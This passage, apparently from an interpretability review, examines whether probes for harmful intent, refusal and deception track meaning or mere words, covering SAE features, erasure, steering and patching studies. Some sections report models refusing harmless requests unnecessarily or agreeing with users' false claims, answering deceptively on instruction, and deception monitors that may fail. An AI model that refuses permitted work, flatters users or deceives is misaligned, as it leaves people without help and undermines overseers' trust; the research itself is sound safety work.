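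Features for groups of related words are much more common. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply each feature's decoder direction by the output head to get a score for each token. A feature passes their test if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24.0% of features pass in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. Because the test requires similar spellings, it mostly finds word families, although Liu and Deng call these features semantic. One of them has "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust" among its top tokens.

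The 24% depends on where Liu and Deng set the test's three thresholds. They put each one at the median for one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each part of the test by construction. The differences between layers are more reliable, since they changed little with different thresholds.

In both Gemma models, the share is high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. Llama-3.1-8B has separate input and output matrices, and its features match them at different depths. Almost none of its early-layer features match clusters of output tokens, but over half of those in the final layer do. Matches between encoder directions and input embeddings become less common with depth and are negligible after the first third of the model. Around layer 11 of 32, both shares are below 1%.

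A match between a last-layer classifier and a last-layer Llama feature is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond the output head. A match in the middle layers is harder to explain this way, but the explanation is still possible because a feature can respond to a word without pointing along that word's row in either matrix.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 features from an ordinary SAE for Qwen3.5-9B. For each feature, they showed a language model ten strongly activating passages, all from different documents. A feature passed if at least six passages shared a concept or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could fully explain. Only 17.2% of the features passed.

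The other 82.8% weren't all lexical, since features with no recognisable pattern also failed. The judge may also have missed some concepts, because it didn't see how strongly each passage activated the feature. Even so, an arbitrary feature from an ordinary SAE probably doesn't represent a clear concept.

### Dictionaries with word-like directions

A dictionary can be far more word-like than usual and still describe the hidden states equally well. VASAE, the method from Zhang and colleagues, adds a second term to the SAE's training loss:

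loss = reconstruction error − λ × average over features of (cosine with the nearest token embedding)

The second term pulls each decoder direction towards the token embedding closest to it at that point in training. On GPT-2-small, a standard SAE and VASAE each explained 96.5% of the variance in the hidden states. In VASAE's dictionaries for layers 0 to 10, 89% to 94% of features had a cosine of at least 0.8 with a token embedding. No feature in the standard SAE reached 0.8, and most had cosines of 0.1 to 0.2.

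Forcing every feature to equal a token embedding produced worse reconstructions than always predicting the average state. The method also had limits in Llama-3.1-8B, where 92.8% of features aligned with tokens in the first layer but few did in the last.

These percentages cover the whole dictionary, including any features that never activate. The anchoring term can move such a feature onto a token without affecting reconstruction. The percentage among regularly active features would be more informative, and could be much lower.

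Good reconstruction doesn't require one particular set of directions. A probe built from a list of refusal words would probably match VASAE's features better than a standard SAE's, even though the probe and the language model would be the same in both comparisons. The researcher should therefore report the cosine between the matched feature and its nearest token. If it is 0.9, matching the feature is nearly the same as matching the token.

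### Why a sparse code can favour words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect lexical features. They consider a hidden state with two parts. One part represents a cue, such as the word "wait" in a chain of reasoning, and always points in the same direction. The other reflects how the reasoning unfolds and spreads over many directions that vary from text to text.

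Suppose each part has a length of about 1, and the second spreads evenly over 100 directions, with a typical component of about 0.1 along each. A common sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. If that amount is 0.3, the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.7, while almost all of the others become zero. By the paper's theorem, less than 0.3% of the second part's squared length remains on average, so the sparse code contains almost nothing except the cue.

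This argument applies only to meaning that is spread over many directions. A concept with a stable direction of its own survives as easily as the word does. Harmful intent might be such a concept, since a single linear direction detects it fairly well, although that direction could be partly lexical.

Ma and colleagues also ran experiments on the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model searched for counterexamples, either ordinary text that activated the feature or a paraphrase of the reasoning that didn't activate it. No feature passed both stages.

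The final result is weaker criticism than it sounds, because a determined search might find counterexamples to any single feature, and perhaps to any linear probe. The insertion test is more useful because a researcher can run it on the probe and its matching feature together. If inserting "bomb" into a recipe raises both scores sharply, the word alone is enough to produce the agreement.

Ordinary SAEs might learn more semantic features if they encoded longer stretches of text. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on hidden states averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, and 34.8% of its features passed their test for concepts, about twice the share for the ordinary SAE. They also tested for backtracking, where a plan changes after an obstacle. When they rewrote the passages without cue words like "wait", the chunk-level feature detected 66% of them, while the features from two token-level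 SAEs detected under 5%.

That comparison probably makes the chunk-level SAE look better than it is. The rewrites removed a standard list of cues, plus words observed to activate the features, but the paper describes such words only for the two token-level SAEs. The chunk-level feature may have responded to other words that stayed in the text. A match with a chunk-level feature still seems more promising than a match with a token-level one, especially for a property of whole requests.

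### Removing gender from a classifier

An apparent success for SAEs shows how easily word-level features can be mistaken for semantic ones. SHIFT, a technique from 2024, removes an unwanted cue from a classifier by switching off the SAE features that a person judges irrelevant to the task. Its test case was a probe that classified short biographies as those of nurses or professors. In the training data, all the nurses were women and all the professors were men. On gender-balanced data, the probe was right only 63% of the time.

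Switching off 55 features related to gender raised accuracy to 88.5%. Switching off only the ten that came from the SAE on the input embeddings, before any layer had combined the words, raised it to 85.6%. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and training a probe on an early layer, without using an SAE, gave 93.7%.

Sam Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, accepts that the task was easier than expected, which makes the result weaker evidence for the method. Marks still defends the general idea, arguing that SHIFT can remove a known cue without labelled examples that separate it from the intended concept. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show that the features captured anything about gender beyond a list of words.

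### Features that survive a change of language

There is also good evidence that SAE features can follow content. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, makes use of the fact that people write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and that a fixed mapping converts one to the other. The study took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added paraphrases that native speakers checked. It then compared the sets of SAE features active at the last token in Gemma-3-27B:

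| Texts compared | What differs | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in two alphabets | Alphabet | 0.73 (average over layers) |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.66 (average) |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 (average) |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Alphabet, language and wording | 0.57 (best layer) |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these, and meaning | 0.13 (average) |

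If two texts activate the same number of features, a Jaccard index of 0.57 means they share about 73% of them, and an index of 0.13 means they share about 23%. A dictionary of pure word detectors could hardly produce this difference between English and Russian.

But the English and Russian texts share more than meaning. Many of the sentences come from news articles and travel guides, so they probably contain the same numbers and recognisable forms of the same names, which an unrelated sentence would lack. They also share a topic, so a feature that responds to violence in any language could contribute to the overlap without distinguishing a request to commit violence from a question about its history. Translating matched-vocabulary pairs would test whether the features make that distinction.

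The results of Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to contradict Karne's, but the two are compatible if an SAE contains both features that depend on the script and features that don't. Verma et al. wrote Hindi and other languages in Latin letters and found that the overlap between the feature sets for the original and romanised text was typically below 0.3. But they looked only at features selected for being active mainly in one language, which it isn't surprising to find depend on the script, while Karne compared all the active features. Serbian speakers also use both alphabets routinely, so the training data probably includes plenty of text in each, while machine-romanised Hindi must be rarer.

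To check whether the features matched the labels that language models had written for them, Karne then selected features that had labels describing content and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. In layer 16, these features were inactive on 14.8% of English paraphrases and 21.1% of Serbian versions. In layer 53, they were inactive on 7.3% and 30.1%, about a fourfold difference.

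Features had to be active in both English and Russian to be selected, which favours those languages and would produce some of the gap even if the features treated all languages alike. This selection bias can't explain why the features missed Serbian more often in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. A feature labelled "violent content" may therefore identify violence reasonably well in English but poorly in other languages, and a researcher who measures agreement only on English prompts wouldn't notice.

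### SAEs on untrained models

An SAE can produce features that look meaningful even when a model's layers contribute only a scrambled copy of the input words. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. A language model generated an explanation of each feature, then used it to classify whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

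The scores for random and trained versions overlapped in the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, and separated more clearly in the smallest. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that the hidden states no longer identified words consistently, the scores fell close to chance. Consistent word identities were apparently enough to produce features that a language model could explain well.

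Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features became less specific to particular tokens in the later layers of trained models, but stayed specific at every depth in random models. A readable explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents meaning, and a response to many different words for the same thing is somewhat better evidence.

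This suggests repeating the comparison on an untrained copy of the model as a control. The researcher trains an SAE and a probe on the copy, using the same text and prompts, and measures how closely the probe agrees with its best-matching SAE feature. If the correlation within each class is 0.6 in the trained model and 0.55 in the untrained copy, most of the agreement could arise without anything the model learned. Cosine similarities are harder to compare between the two models, because their hidden states may vary along different numbers of directions.

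### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Retraining the SAE can also change the result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one component of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% appeared in both runs. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active, now a common design, were less stable than an older type that penalises the sum of the coefficients.

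A probe can therefore match a feature from one SAE training run but none from the next, which is another reason to repeat the comparison with several SAEs. But a match that appears in all of them isn't necessarily semantic, because they all learn from the same hidden states, and a common word such as "kill" could easily produce a similar feature each time.

### SAE features as inputs to a probe

If an SAE isolated the concepts that matter, a classifier built on its features should do well, particularly when training data are scarce or the test data differ from the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually the top 16 or 128, while the baseline methods used the hidden state directly.

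For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score and then measured its test score. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't improve the average score when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test prompts differed in style or language from the training prompts, SAE probes often generalised worse than plain logistic regression.

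The SAE probes improved when they used more features. If one feature captured each concept cleanly, adding a 128th feature should help little. The improvement suggests that the information is spread over many features, though the extra features could also pick up surface cues.

Researchers disagree about how much this counts against SAEs. Marks argues that even a perfect dictionary might not help, because there was never a strong reason to expect a classifier that uses a few clean concepts to generalise better than one that uses the whole hidden state. A researcher who had worked on probes for harmful intent replied that a large gap between SAE probes and plain ones is still a bad sign. It implies the SAE failed to find the right concept, either because it is a poor SAE or because harmful intent isn't a single concept for the model.

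Another participant suggested that the model may have a concept close to harmful intent that differs from the definition behind the benchmark's labels. A probe trained on those labels would learn the benchmark's version, while the SAE would find the model's, so we would expect only moderate agreement even if both worked perfectly. This is plausible but hard to test, because a small difference between the two concepts looks much like a probe relying slightly on particular words.

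### Concepts that are split, absorbed or missing

A low match is at least as ambiguous, because feature splitting can produce one even when a small group of features together would reproduce the probe's score.

A related problem, *feature absorption*, can hide a match even when the directions agree perfectly. Suppose the hidden state for a prompt about a bomb contains v + b, where v is a violence direction, b is a perpendicular direction for bombs, and each has length 1. An SAE could reconstruct this sum equally well with two active features or with a single feature along (v + b)/√2 and a coefficient of about 1.41. Sparsity favours the single feature. The general violence feature then stays inactive on prompts about bombs, though it responds to other violence. A probe along v would have a cosine of 1 with the general violence feature, but on every bomb prompt the probe would detect violence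 while the feature stayed inactive.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) shows that a simple concept can take several features. In Pythia-70M, different features mark a plural noun, the plural subject of a sentence, and the need to produce a plural verb. A probe for "plural" could match any of these, depending on the token and layer it reads.

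Removing the plural features from a subject made the model choose singular verbs. The features for singular nouns had less effect, which suggests that the model treats singular mainly as the absence of plural. A probe for singular subjects might therefore have no strong match in the SAE dictionary, even though the model handles the distinction well. Something similar could happen with harmlessness, which a model may represent as the absence of anything alarming.

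The dictionary may also lack the concept. An SAE is trained to reconstruct hidden states from ordinary text, and a rare kind of harmful request contributes little to the average error. If the probe works nearly as well on the part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct as on the whole state, its low match with the SAE's features probably reflects a limitation of the SAE.

### How far agreement should change one's mind

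A small calculation shows why moderate agreement can leave the main question open. Suppose that before the comparison there is a 20% chance that the probe's direction is an accident of training, a 40% chance that it follows words or the structure of the output head, and a 40% chance that it follows meaning. Suppose also that moderate agreement would occur 10% of the time for an accidental direction, 70% for a lexical one and 50% for a semantic one. The lexical figure is higher on the assumption that dictionaries contain words more reliably than concepts. All of these numbers are invented, but they give:

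| Explanation of the probe | Before | After moderate agreement | After low agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident of training | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| Words or output head | 40% | 56% | 24% |
| Meaning | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Moderate agreement has made an accident much less likely, but it has not changed the probability that the probe follows meaning. If lexical and semantic probes each had a 60% chance of matching a feature, the probability of each explanation would rise to 48%, and we still couldn't use agreement to distinguish between them.

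The first row matters less in practice. A probe that scores well on several hundred new prompts is unlikely to be an accident of training, and testing it this way takes less work than obtaining an SAE. For a well-tested probe, a moderate match with an SAE feature therefore adds little unless the researcher also finds out what the feature responds to.

Moderate agreement with an SAE feature doesn't show that the probe detects a single concept. Much of the probe's direction may not overlap with the feature's, and the feature itself may respond to several things. The agreement also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that only some of the features on plural nouns affected the verb.

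Comparisons that separate words from meaning are much more informative. Suppose the probe and the feature also agree on which prompt in each matched-vocabulary pair is harmful, and that the chance of such agreement is 10% for a lexical probe and 50% for a semantic one. For the middle column of the table, the chance that the probe follows meaning would then rise from 40% to nearly 80%.

Several patterns should change confidence in semantic structure:

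| Result | Confidence that the probe follows meaning |
|---|---|
| Inserting alarming words into harmless text raises both the probe's and the feature's scores | Falls |
| The match is about as strong in an untrained copy of the model | Falls |
| The feature points almost exactly along a token's vector | Falls, unless the probe also works on prompts without related words |
| The match recurs in several SAEs, but only on ordinary prompts | Hardly changes |
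| The probe and the feature agree within matched-vocabulary pairs and on translations | Rises |
| No single feature matches, but a small group reproduces the probe on new wording | Rises, and suggests a split concept |
| Nothing in the dictionary matches, but the probe works on new wording | Stays high, and the SAE is the more likely problem |
| Nothing matches, and the probe fails on new wording | Falls, mostly because of the second result |

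In the last two rows, most of the evidence comes from the reworded prompts. For a researcher who can run only one more experiment, testing the probe on new wording is usually more useful than training another SAE.

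## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe that works on new wording may still read information that doesn't affect the model's reply, since hidden states contain a lot of such information. To find out whether the model uses the probe's direction, the researcher has to change the hidden state along that direction, run the remaining layers, and see whether the model behaves differently.

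Even when a model uses the direction a probe reads, that direction may not represent meaning, because a model can also respond to particular words. If it refuses to explain how to kill a Python process because of the word "kill", the direction for "kill" affects its behaviour, and a lexical probe describes the model correctly. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, found a similar problem in arithmetic. Some of the geometric shapes in hidden states belonged to the concept they were probing and others came from a related concept, but both kinds changed the output about equally often.

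There are three common interventions. In the formulas, u is a direction of length 1, h is the hidden state, and h′ is the hidden state from another text.

| Intervention | New state | What a change in behaviour suggests | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase | h − (u · h)u | The model needed this direction | Erase other directions that carry as much of the state |
| Add (steering) | h + αu | A push along this direction is enough | Push equally hard along random and single-word directions |
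| Swap (patching) | h + (u · h′ − u · h)u | This component carries the difference between the texts | Swap between texts with the same label |

### Erasing a direction

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. The method, with a check on the erasure that a later study added, is:

1. Train a probe and find the directions it uses.
2. Remove them from the hidden states and run the rest of the model.
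3. Train a new probe on the edited states. If it still finds the property, the erasure was incomplete.
4. Measure how much worse the model does at its task.
5. Remove the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage, there is no evidence that the model used the property.
6. Give the model the erased labels directly and see whether its performance recovers.

The original study erased information by training a linear classifier, removing its directions, and repeating this on what was left. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared this with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average state and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes everything that a linear classifier could use. BERT predicted 94.1% of words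 correctly before erasure. The table shows its accuracy after each method, with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

| Erased property | Repeated classifiers | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

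For the first two properties, erasure with repeated classifiers did less damage than erasing random directions. It removed 779 and 765 directions, and the standard BERT has only 768 dimensions, so little of the hidden state can have been left. Mean projection removed 41 and 45. With the methods that removed fewer directions, erasing grammatical information did much more harm than erasing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses that information.

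Restoring the labels after the gentler erasures brought accuracy to 96–97%. This exceeds the unedited model's accuracy, so the labels may have supplied more than the erasure removed.

A single random control can mislead. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a model's hidden state and tested whether the model could still tell if one sentence follows from another. With as few as three directions, performance ranged from the original level to far below it, depending on which directions were drawn. Researchers should draw many random sets and report the spread in performance.

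Erasing the random directions must also remove about as much of the state as erasing the probe's direction does. In 4,096 dimensions, one random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of a state's squared length if that length is spread evenly, so erasing it barely changes the state. A better control erases directions along which the prompts' states vary as much as they do along the probe's direction.

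Tiwari and colleagues erased SAE features from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to answer deceptively, judged statements as True or False. Some features ranked high both for the truth probe and for their influence on the model's answer. Erasing 16 of these flipped 13% of the answers, and erasing 54 flipped 27%. Erasing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and erasing random features flipped 1%. Erasing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) likewise finds that, in two smaller models, the features behind a probe's score overlap little with those behind the generated text.

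The 1% for random features is a weak baseline, because most of those features were probably inactive on these prompts. The shared features also had an advantage, because Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their influence on the answer. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% and the probe-only ones 8.5%, a small difference in the expected direction.

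### Steering by promoting words

Adding a direction can appear to control a concept when it only makes certain words more likely. If the researcher adds αu to the normalised final state, the logits change by αW_U u, whatever the prompt. In the toy model from the start, adding (1.2, −1.2) to the harmless request's normalised state raises the logits of "sorry" and "cannot" by 2.4 each and lowers that of "sure" by 2.4, which makes the logits identical to those of the harmful request. The same addition would shift the logits towards refusal after any prompt, so this result does not show that the direction makes the model represent the request as harmful.

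*AutoLexSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from lists of associated words. In Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors raised the score for refusal from 0.46 to 1.66 and the score for honesty from 0.39 to 1.54. The standard method of subtracting average states for contrasting examples reached 1.36 and 1.24, and had about twice as much effect as the word-based vectors on prompts where the behaviour was inappropriate. A vector made from word associations can therefore change behaviour strongly and selectively, so neither property shows that a vector represents more than words.

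The measure of success can make this problem worse. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of words associated with it. At steering strengths that kept the text fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Random directions showed the same pattern. If a prompt already makes refusal words likely, steering in almost any direction might make some of them more likely, so a random-direction control is essential here too.

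A better measure is the model's choice between answer labels whose meanings can be swapped. The researcher could ask the model to label harmful requests "A" and harmless ones "B", then reverse the labels for half of the prompts. A direction that represents harm should favour "A" in one half and "B" in the other, while a direction that promotes "A" would favour it in both.

When Tiwari and colleagues erased the shared features on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. They treat this consistency as a sign that the features control the model's decision, but a bias towards the word "False" would produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two, the experiment needs a control that asks "Is this statement false?" for half of the statements.

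Steering can also have unintended effects. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, labelled sentences for sentiment, subject area, tense and voice (active or passive). Most SAE features predicted only one of these, but steering a feature often changed several. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the ratio of the effect on the intended concept to the total effect on the others averaged 0.25, so the side effects were typically much larger than the intended effect. Steering along a harm direction could similarly change the model's tone or subject, so the researcher should measure those as well.

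### When a readable direction doesn't steer

A failed steering experiment is also hard to interpret. Shafran and Geva show that, for a small push, the change in a concept's probability is the product of three factors:

- Capacity is how much the push changes the output at all.
- Responsiveness is how easily the concept's words can gain probability in this context.
- Alignment is how well the changes in the logits match the concept's words.

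In the experiments, low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make steering suppress the intended concept. The best direction also depended on context. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

A model might therefore use a harm direction when deciding whether to refuse, even if pushing its activations along that direction has no visible effect on a neutral prompt where refusal words are extremely unlikely. Borderline requests would be a fairer test.

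### Matching the change in the logits

Two directions of equal length can have very different effects on the output. A *logit-matched* control scales each push so that it changes the logits by the same amount:

1. Apply the edit and record the change in every logit.
2. Subtract the average change, which softmax would cancel.
3. Take the root mean square of what remains.
4. Scale the random edits until they give the same value.

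*HeadEdit* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) uses this control to correct a model that refuses or calls tools unnecessarily, or gives in to users' false claims. For each prompt, it takes the difference between the final hidden states for a good and a bad reply. The main directions along which these differences vary form a small subspace. Before a new hidden state reaches the output head, HeadEdit shrinks, removes or reverses the part of it that lies in this subspace.

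The hidden states contained plenty of information about the right decision. A probe on the full state predicted whether a prompt needed a tool with an AUROC of 0.939. A probe on only the state's eight coordinates in HeadEdit's subspace scored 0.810, and one on eight random coordinates scored 0.711. Another set of probes predicted which of the model's mistakes HeadEdit would correct. These scored 0.694 on the full state, 0.693 on HeadEdit's subspace, and 0.560 on random subspaces. The first two scores are so close partly because of how HeadEdit works, since the size and direction of each correction depend only on the eight coordinates in its subspace.

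The steering results distinguish more clearly between subspaces that predict behaviour and subspaces that control it. Larger random subspaces also predicted behaviour well, but editing them had almost no effect. When edits were matched by how much they changed the logits, only HeadEdit's own subspace consistently improved performance on all three tasks.

This doesn't show that the subspace is semantic. HeadEdit edits the model after the last layer and only at the first position of the reply, so it can affect the reply only through the choice of the first token. A direction that favoured the opening token of a direct answer over that of a tool call could also pass the test. Comparing HeadEdit with a random edit that has the same average change over the whole vocabulary doesn't control for this, because the random edit spreads its effect over thousands of irrelevant tokens. The researcher should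 also match the change in the difference between the two opening tokens.

In Qwen3-4B, HeadEdit raised the share of harmless requests the model answered from 57.3% to 72.2%, while refusals of unsafe requests stayed at 70.5%. This is some evidence that the correction depends on the request rather than being a fixed bias towards certain words, though He, Zhao and colleagues chose the settings partly to preserve unsafe refusals.

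They also report a case where changing the logits didn't change what the model wrote. They added a fixed vector at the last layer of Qwen3-4B, and the L2 norm of the resulting logit change averaged between 4 and 21, depending on the task. Spread evenly over the vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, that is about 0.01 to 0.05 per token, so the result is weak evidence about whether a larger fixed vector would change the output.

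### Injected concepts and the output head

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether alignment with the output head explains how a model can detect and name an injected concept. The paper adds vectors for concepts such as "bread" to Gemma3-27B's hidden states, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Alignment can easily explain why the model names the concept, since a "bread" vector can promote the word "bread", but it less easily explains detection, because the vector has no obvious connection to the word "yes".

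The researchers rotated the vectors of concepts that the model usually missed towards the nearest rows of the output head. Detection did not rise, as it should have if it depended on how easily the head could read a vector. Across 500 concepts, the largest logit a vector produced for any token was almost uncorrelated with detection (0.087). The logit of the concept's own name had a moderate correlation with detection (0.367), so readability by the head may still play some part.

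Another experiment reversed the sign of the added vector. If adding a vector directly raises the logit of "yes" relative to "no", subtracting it should lower that logit. But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between their vectors triggered detection whether it was added or subtracted, which a direct effect on the output head's logits can't explain. The same check is useful for a harm probe. If adding and subtracting the probe's direction both increase refusals, the model may be responding to the disturbance rather than to harm.

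### Swapping a component from another text

Patching uses values from real texts, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a steering strength. For a harm probe, they would swap the parts of the hidden states along the probe's direction between a harmful prompt and its harmless partner, then check whether the model's decisions switch too. The same swap between two harmful prompts should leave the decision mostly unchanged. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, a successful swap suggests that the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while erasure tests what happens without it.

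The introspection study tested whether a single direction accounts for detection. It took concepts the model usually detected and replaced part of each with the matching part of a concept the model usually missed. Swapping only the component along the direction that best separated the two groups' averages lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping everything else lowered it to 44.4%, so that one direction does not fully explain detection.

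Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used SAE features to patch relations between words, such as synonyms and opposites. They trained probes to recognise these relations and picked the features with the largest weights, at most 1% of the dictionary. They then inserted these features into the hidden states for unrelated pairs, or removed them from related ones:

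| Model | Increase in pairs the probe assigned to the inserted relation | Pairs the probe stopped classifying correctly after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 to 79 points | 24% to 62% |
| GPT-2 | 2 to 9 points | 4% to 14% |
| Pythia-70M | 16 to 25 points | 14% to 21% |

The ranges cover the four relations. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect. But these figures measure changes in the probe's classification, and Diera and Scherp make no claim about the model's output. Features with large weights in the probe tend to move its score, and random features usually have smaller weights. The experiment shows that a fairly small set of features can control the Llama probe, but not that Llama uses them to relate words.

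They also tested new sentence templates on Llama. Inserting features produced an average increase of 72 points with the original template, 48 with a new template, and 70 with just the two words. The effect therefore didn't depend entirely on the original phrasing, but all three tests used the same word pairs.

### Syntax probes and grammatical performance

If probe scores reflected what models use, models with better syntax probes should also handle grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their probes reconstructed which words in a sentence depend on each other. To reduce the influence of word meaning, the researchers first subtracted each word's input embedding from its hidden state. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher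 probability than a nearly identical incorrect one.

None of the three types of probe significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. The best known, the structural probe, explained about 8% of the variation between models (p = 0.117). With only 32 models, the study could have missed a modest relationship but should have detected a strong one.

The results for individual sentences were no better. For some difficult constructions, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the crucial link, such as the one between a subject and its verb. The probe's success on that link matched the model's success on the sentence only 40% to 60% of the time.

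Two of the probes predicted accuracy on one of 13 grammatical topics, the agreement of words like "himself" with the nouns they refer to. But a control probe trained on similarities between word vectors, rather than on syntax, also correlated strongly with one of the benchmark's grammar tasks. An isolated correlation is therefore poor evidence that models use what a syntax probe reads. The study doesn't rule out that models use syntax, since they could use it in a form that these probes don't detect.

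### Erasing the words and testing on new wording

A purely lexical direction can pass an erasure, steering or swap test if the model acts on words. The best way to separate words from meaning is to erase the lexical subspace first, then test both the probe and the intervention on reworded prompts:

1. Estimate the subspace for the predictive words and their relatives, as in the comparison with SAE features. Remove it at every position of the chosen layer, because later layers could otherwise recover the words from other positions.
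2. Refit the probe on the edited states. Test it on reworded pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that contain none of the alarming words from training.
3. With the lexical subspace still removed, swap the component along the refitted probe's direction within each pair.
4. Record whether the model's decision follows the swap, using answer labels that change meaning for half of the prompts.
5. Repeat the swap with directions for single words such as "kill", and with random directions that change the logits equally. Also repeat the whole test after removing equally many other directions in place of the lexical ones.

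| Refitted probe on new wording | Decision follows the swap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Yes | The model uses a representation of meaning |
| Works | No | The model represents the meaning but doesn't use it here, or uses it along other directions |
| Fails | Yes | The edit favours certain answers or disturbs the model |
| Fails | No | The probe relied on words, or the erasure removed meaning as well |

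Suppose the probe's AUROC on new wording is 0.88 before erasing the lexical subspace, 0.84 after erasing it, and 0.86 after removing the comparison directions instead. Suppose also that the swap changes the decision in 35% of pairs, while the single-word and random directions change it in 5%. Words would then explain little of the probe's performance or the swap's effect. If erasing the lexical subspace lowered the AUROC to 0.55, while removing the comparison directions still left it at 0.86, the probe would depend mostly on words.

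Another useful check is how the model behaves after the erasure alone. If it stops refusing harmful requests, and removing the comparison directions doesn't have the same effect, the model itself may have relied on lexical information. The test is limited because linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces of the words. None of the studies described here carried out all five steps.

### The objection from unnatural states

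Interventions can push a model into states that no real text produces, and its behaviour in those states may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Erasing even one direction can do this. If harmless prompts average 8 along a direction and harmful ones average 10, setting both to 0 shifts them by 8 and 10, although they differ by only 2. Setting both to 9 also removes the difference, but shifts each average by only 1. Mueller and colleagues set features to five times their highest activation in the training data, so some of the side effects may come from the size of the push.

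Researchers can at least check whether an edit obviously damages the model. When Tiwari and colleagues erased the shared features, the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The edit removed an average of 5.7% of the hidden state's length and changed the next-token probabilities only slightly (a KL divergence of 0.11 nats). He, Zhao and colleagues had the unedited model score the text that followed HeadEdit's change. The text's perplexity stayed below 2.51, so on average each token was about as predictable as a choice between two or three equally likely tokens.

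These checks make severe damage unlikely, but a model can still write fluently when its internal state is unusual. Small swaps between similar prompts are safer, though they can also combine components that never occur together. The objection is strongest when only a large push works, and weaker when erasing, adding and swapping modest amounts all give consistent results.

### Monitors that only need to predict

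A developer who wants to flag harmful requests may not care whether the model uses the probe's direction. A probe can reliably detect a dangerous request even if the model doesn't use that information and answers anyway, which is when a monitor is most useful.

Requiring causal influence can also make detection slightly worse. Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only directions with a large effect on the output. Median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. A monitor that only needs to detect a concept would do better with the ordinary probe.

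The reply is right for monitors of requests, as long as they work on new wording and on the kinds of prompts they will be used on. It is less convincing for monitors of the model's own intentions. A deception probe might detect situations in which models often lie without detecting whether this model has decided to lie. If lying is common in the test situations, the probe could score well and still flag honest replies. Testing it on honest and deceptive replies to the same prompt would expose this. Swapping the component the probe reads between the two runs, before the model answers, would help show whether that component affects the decision.
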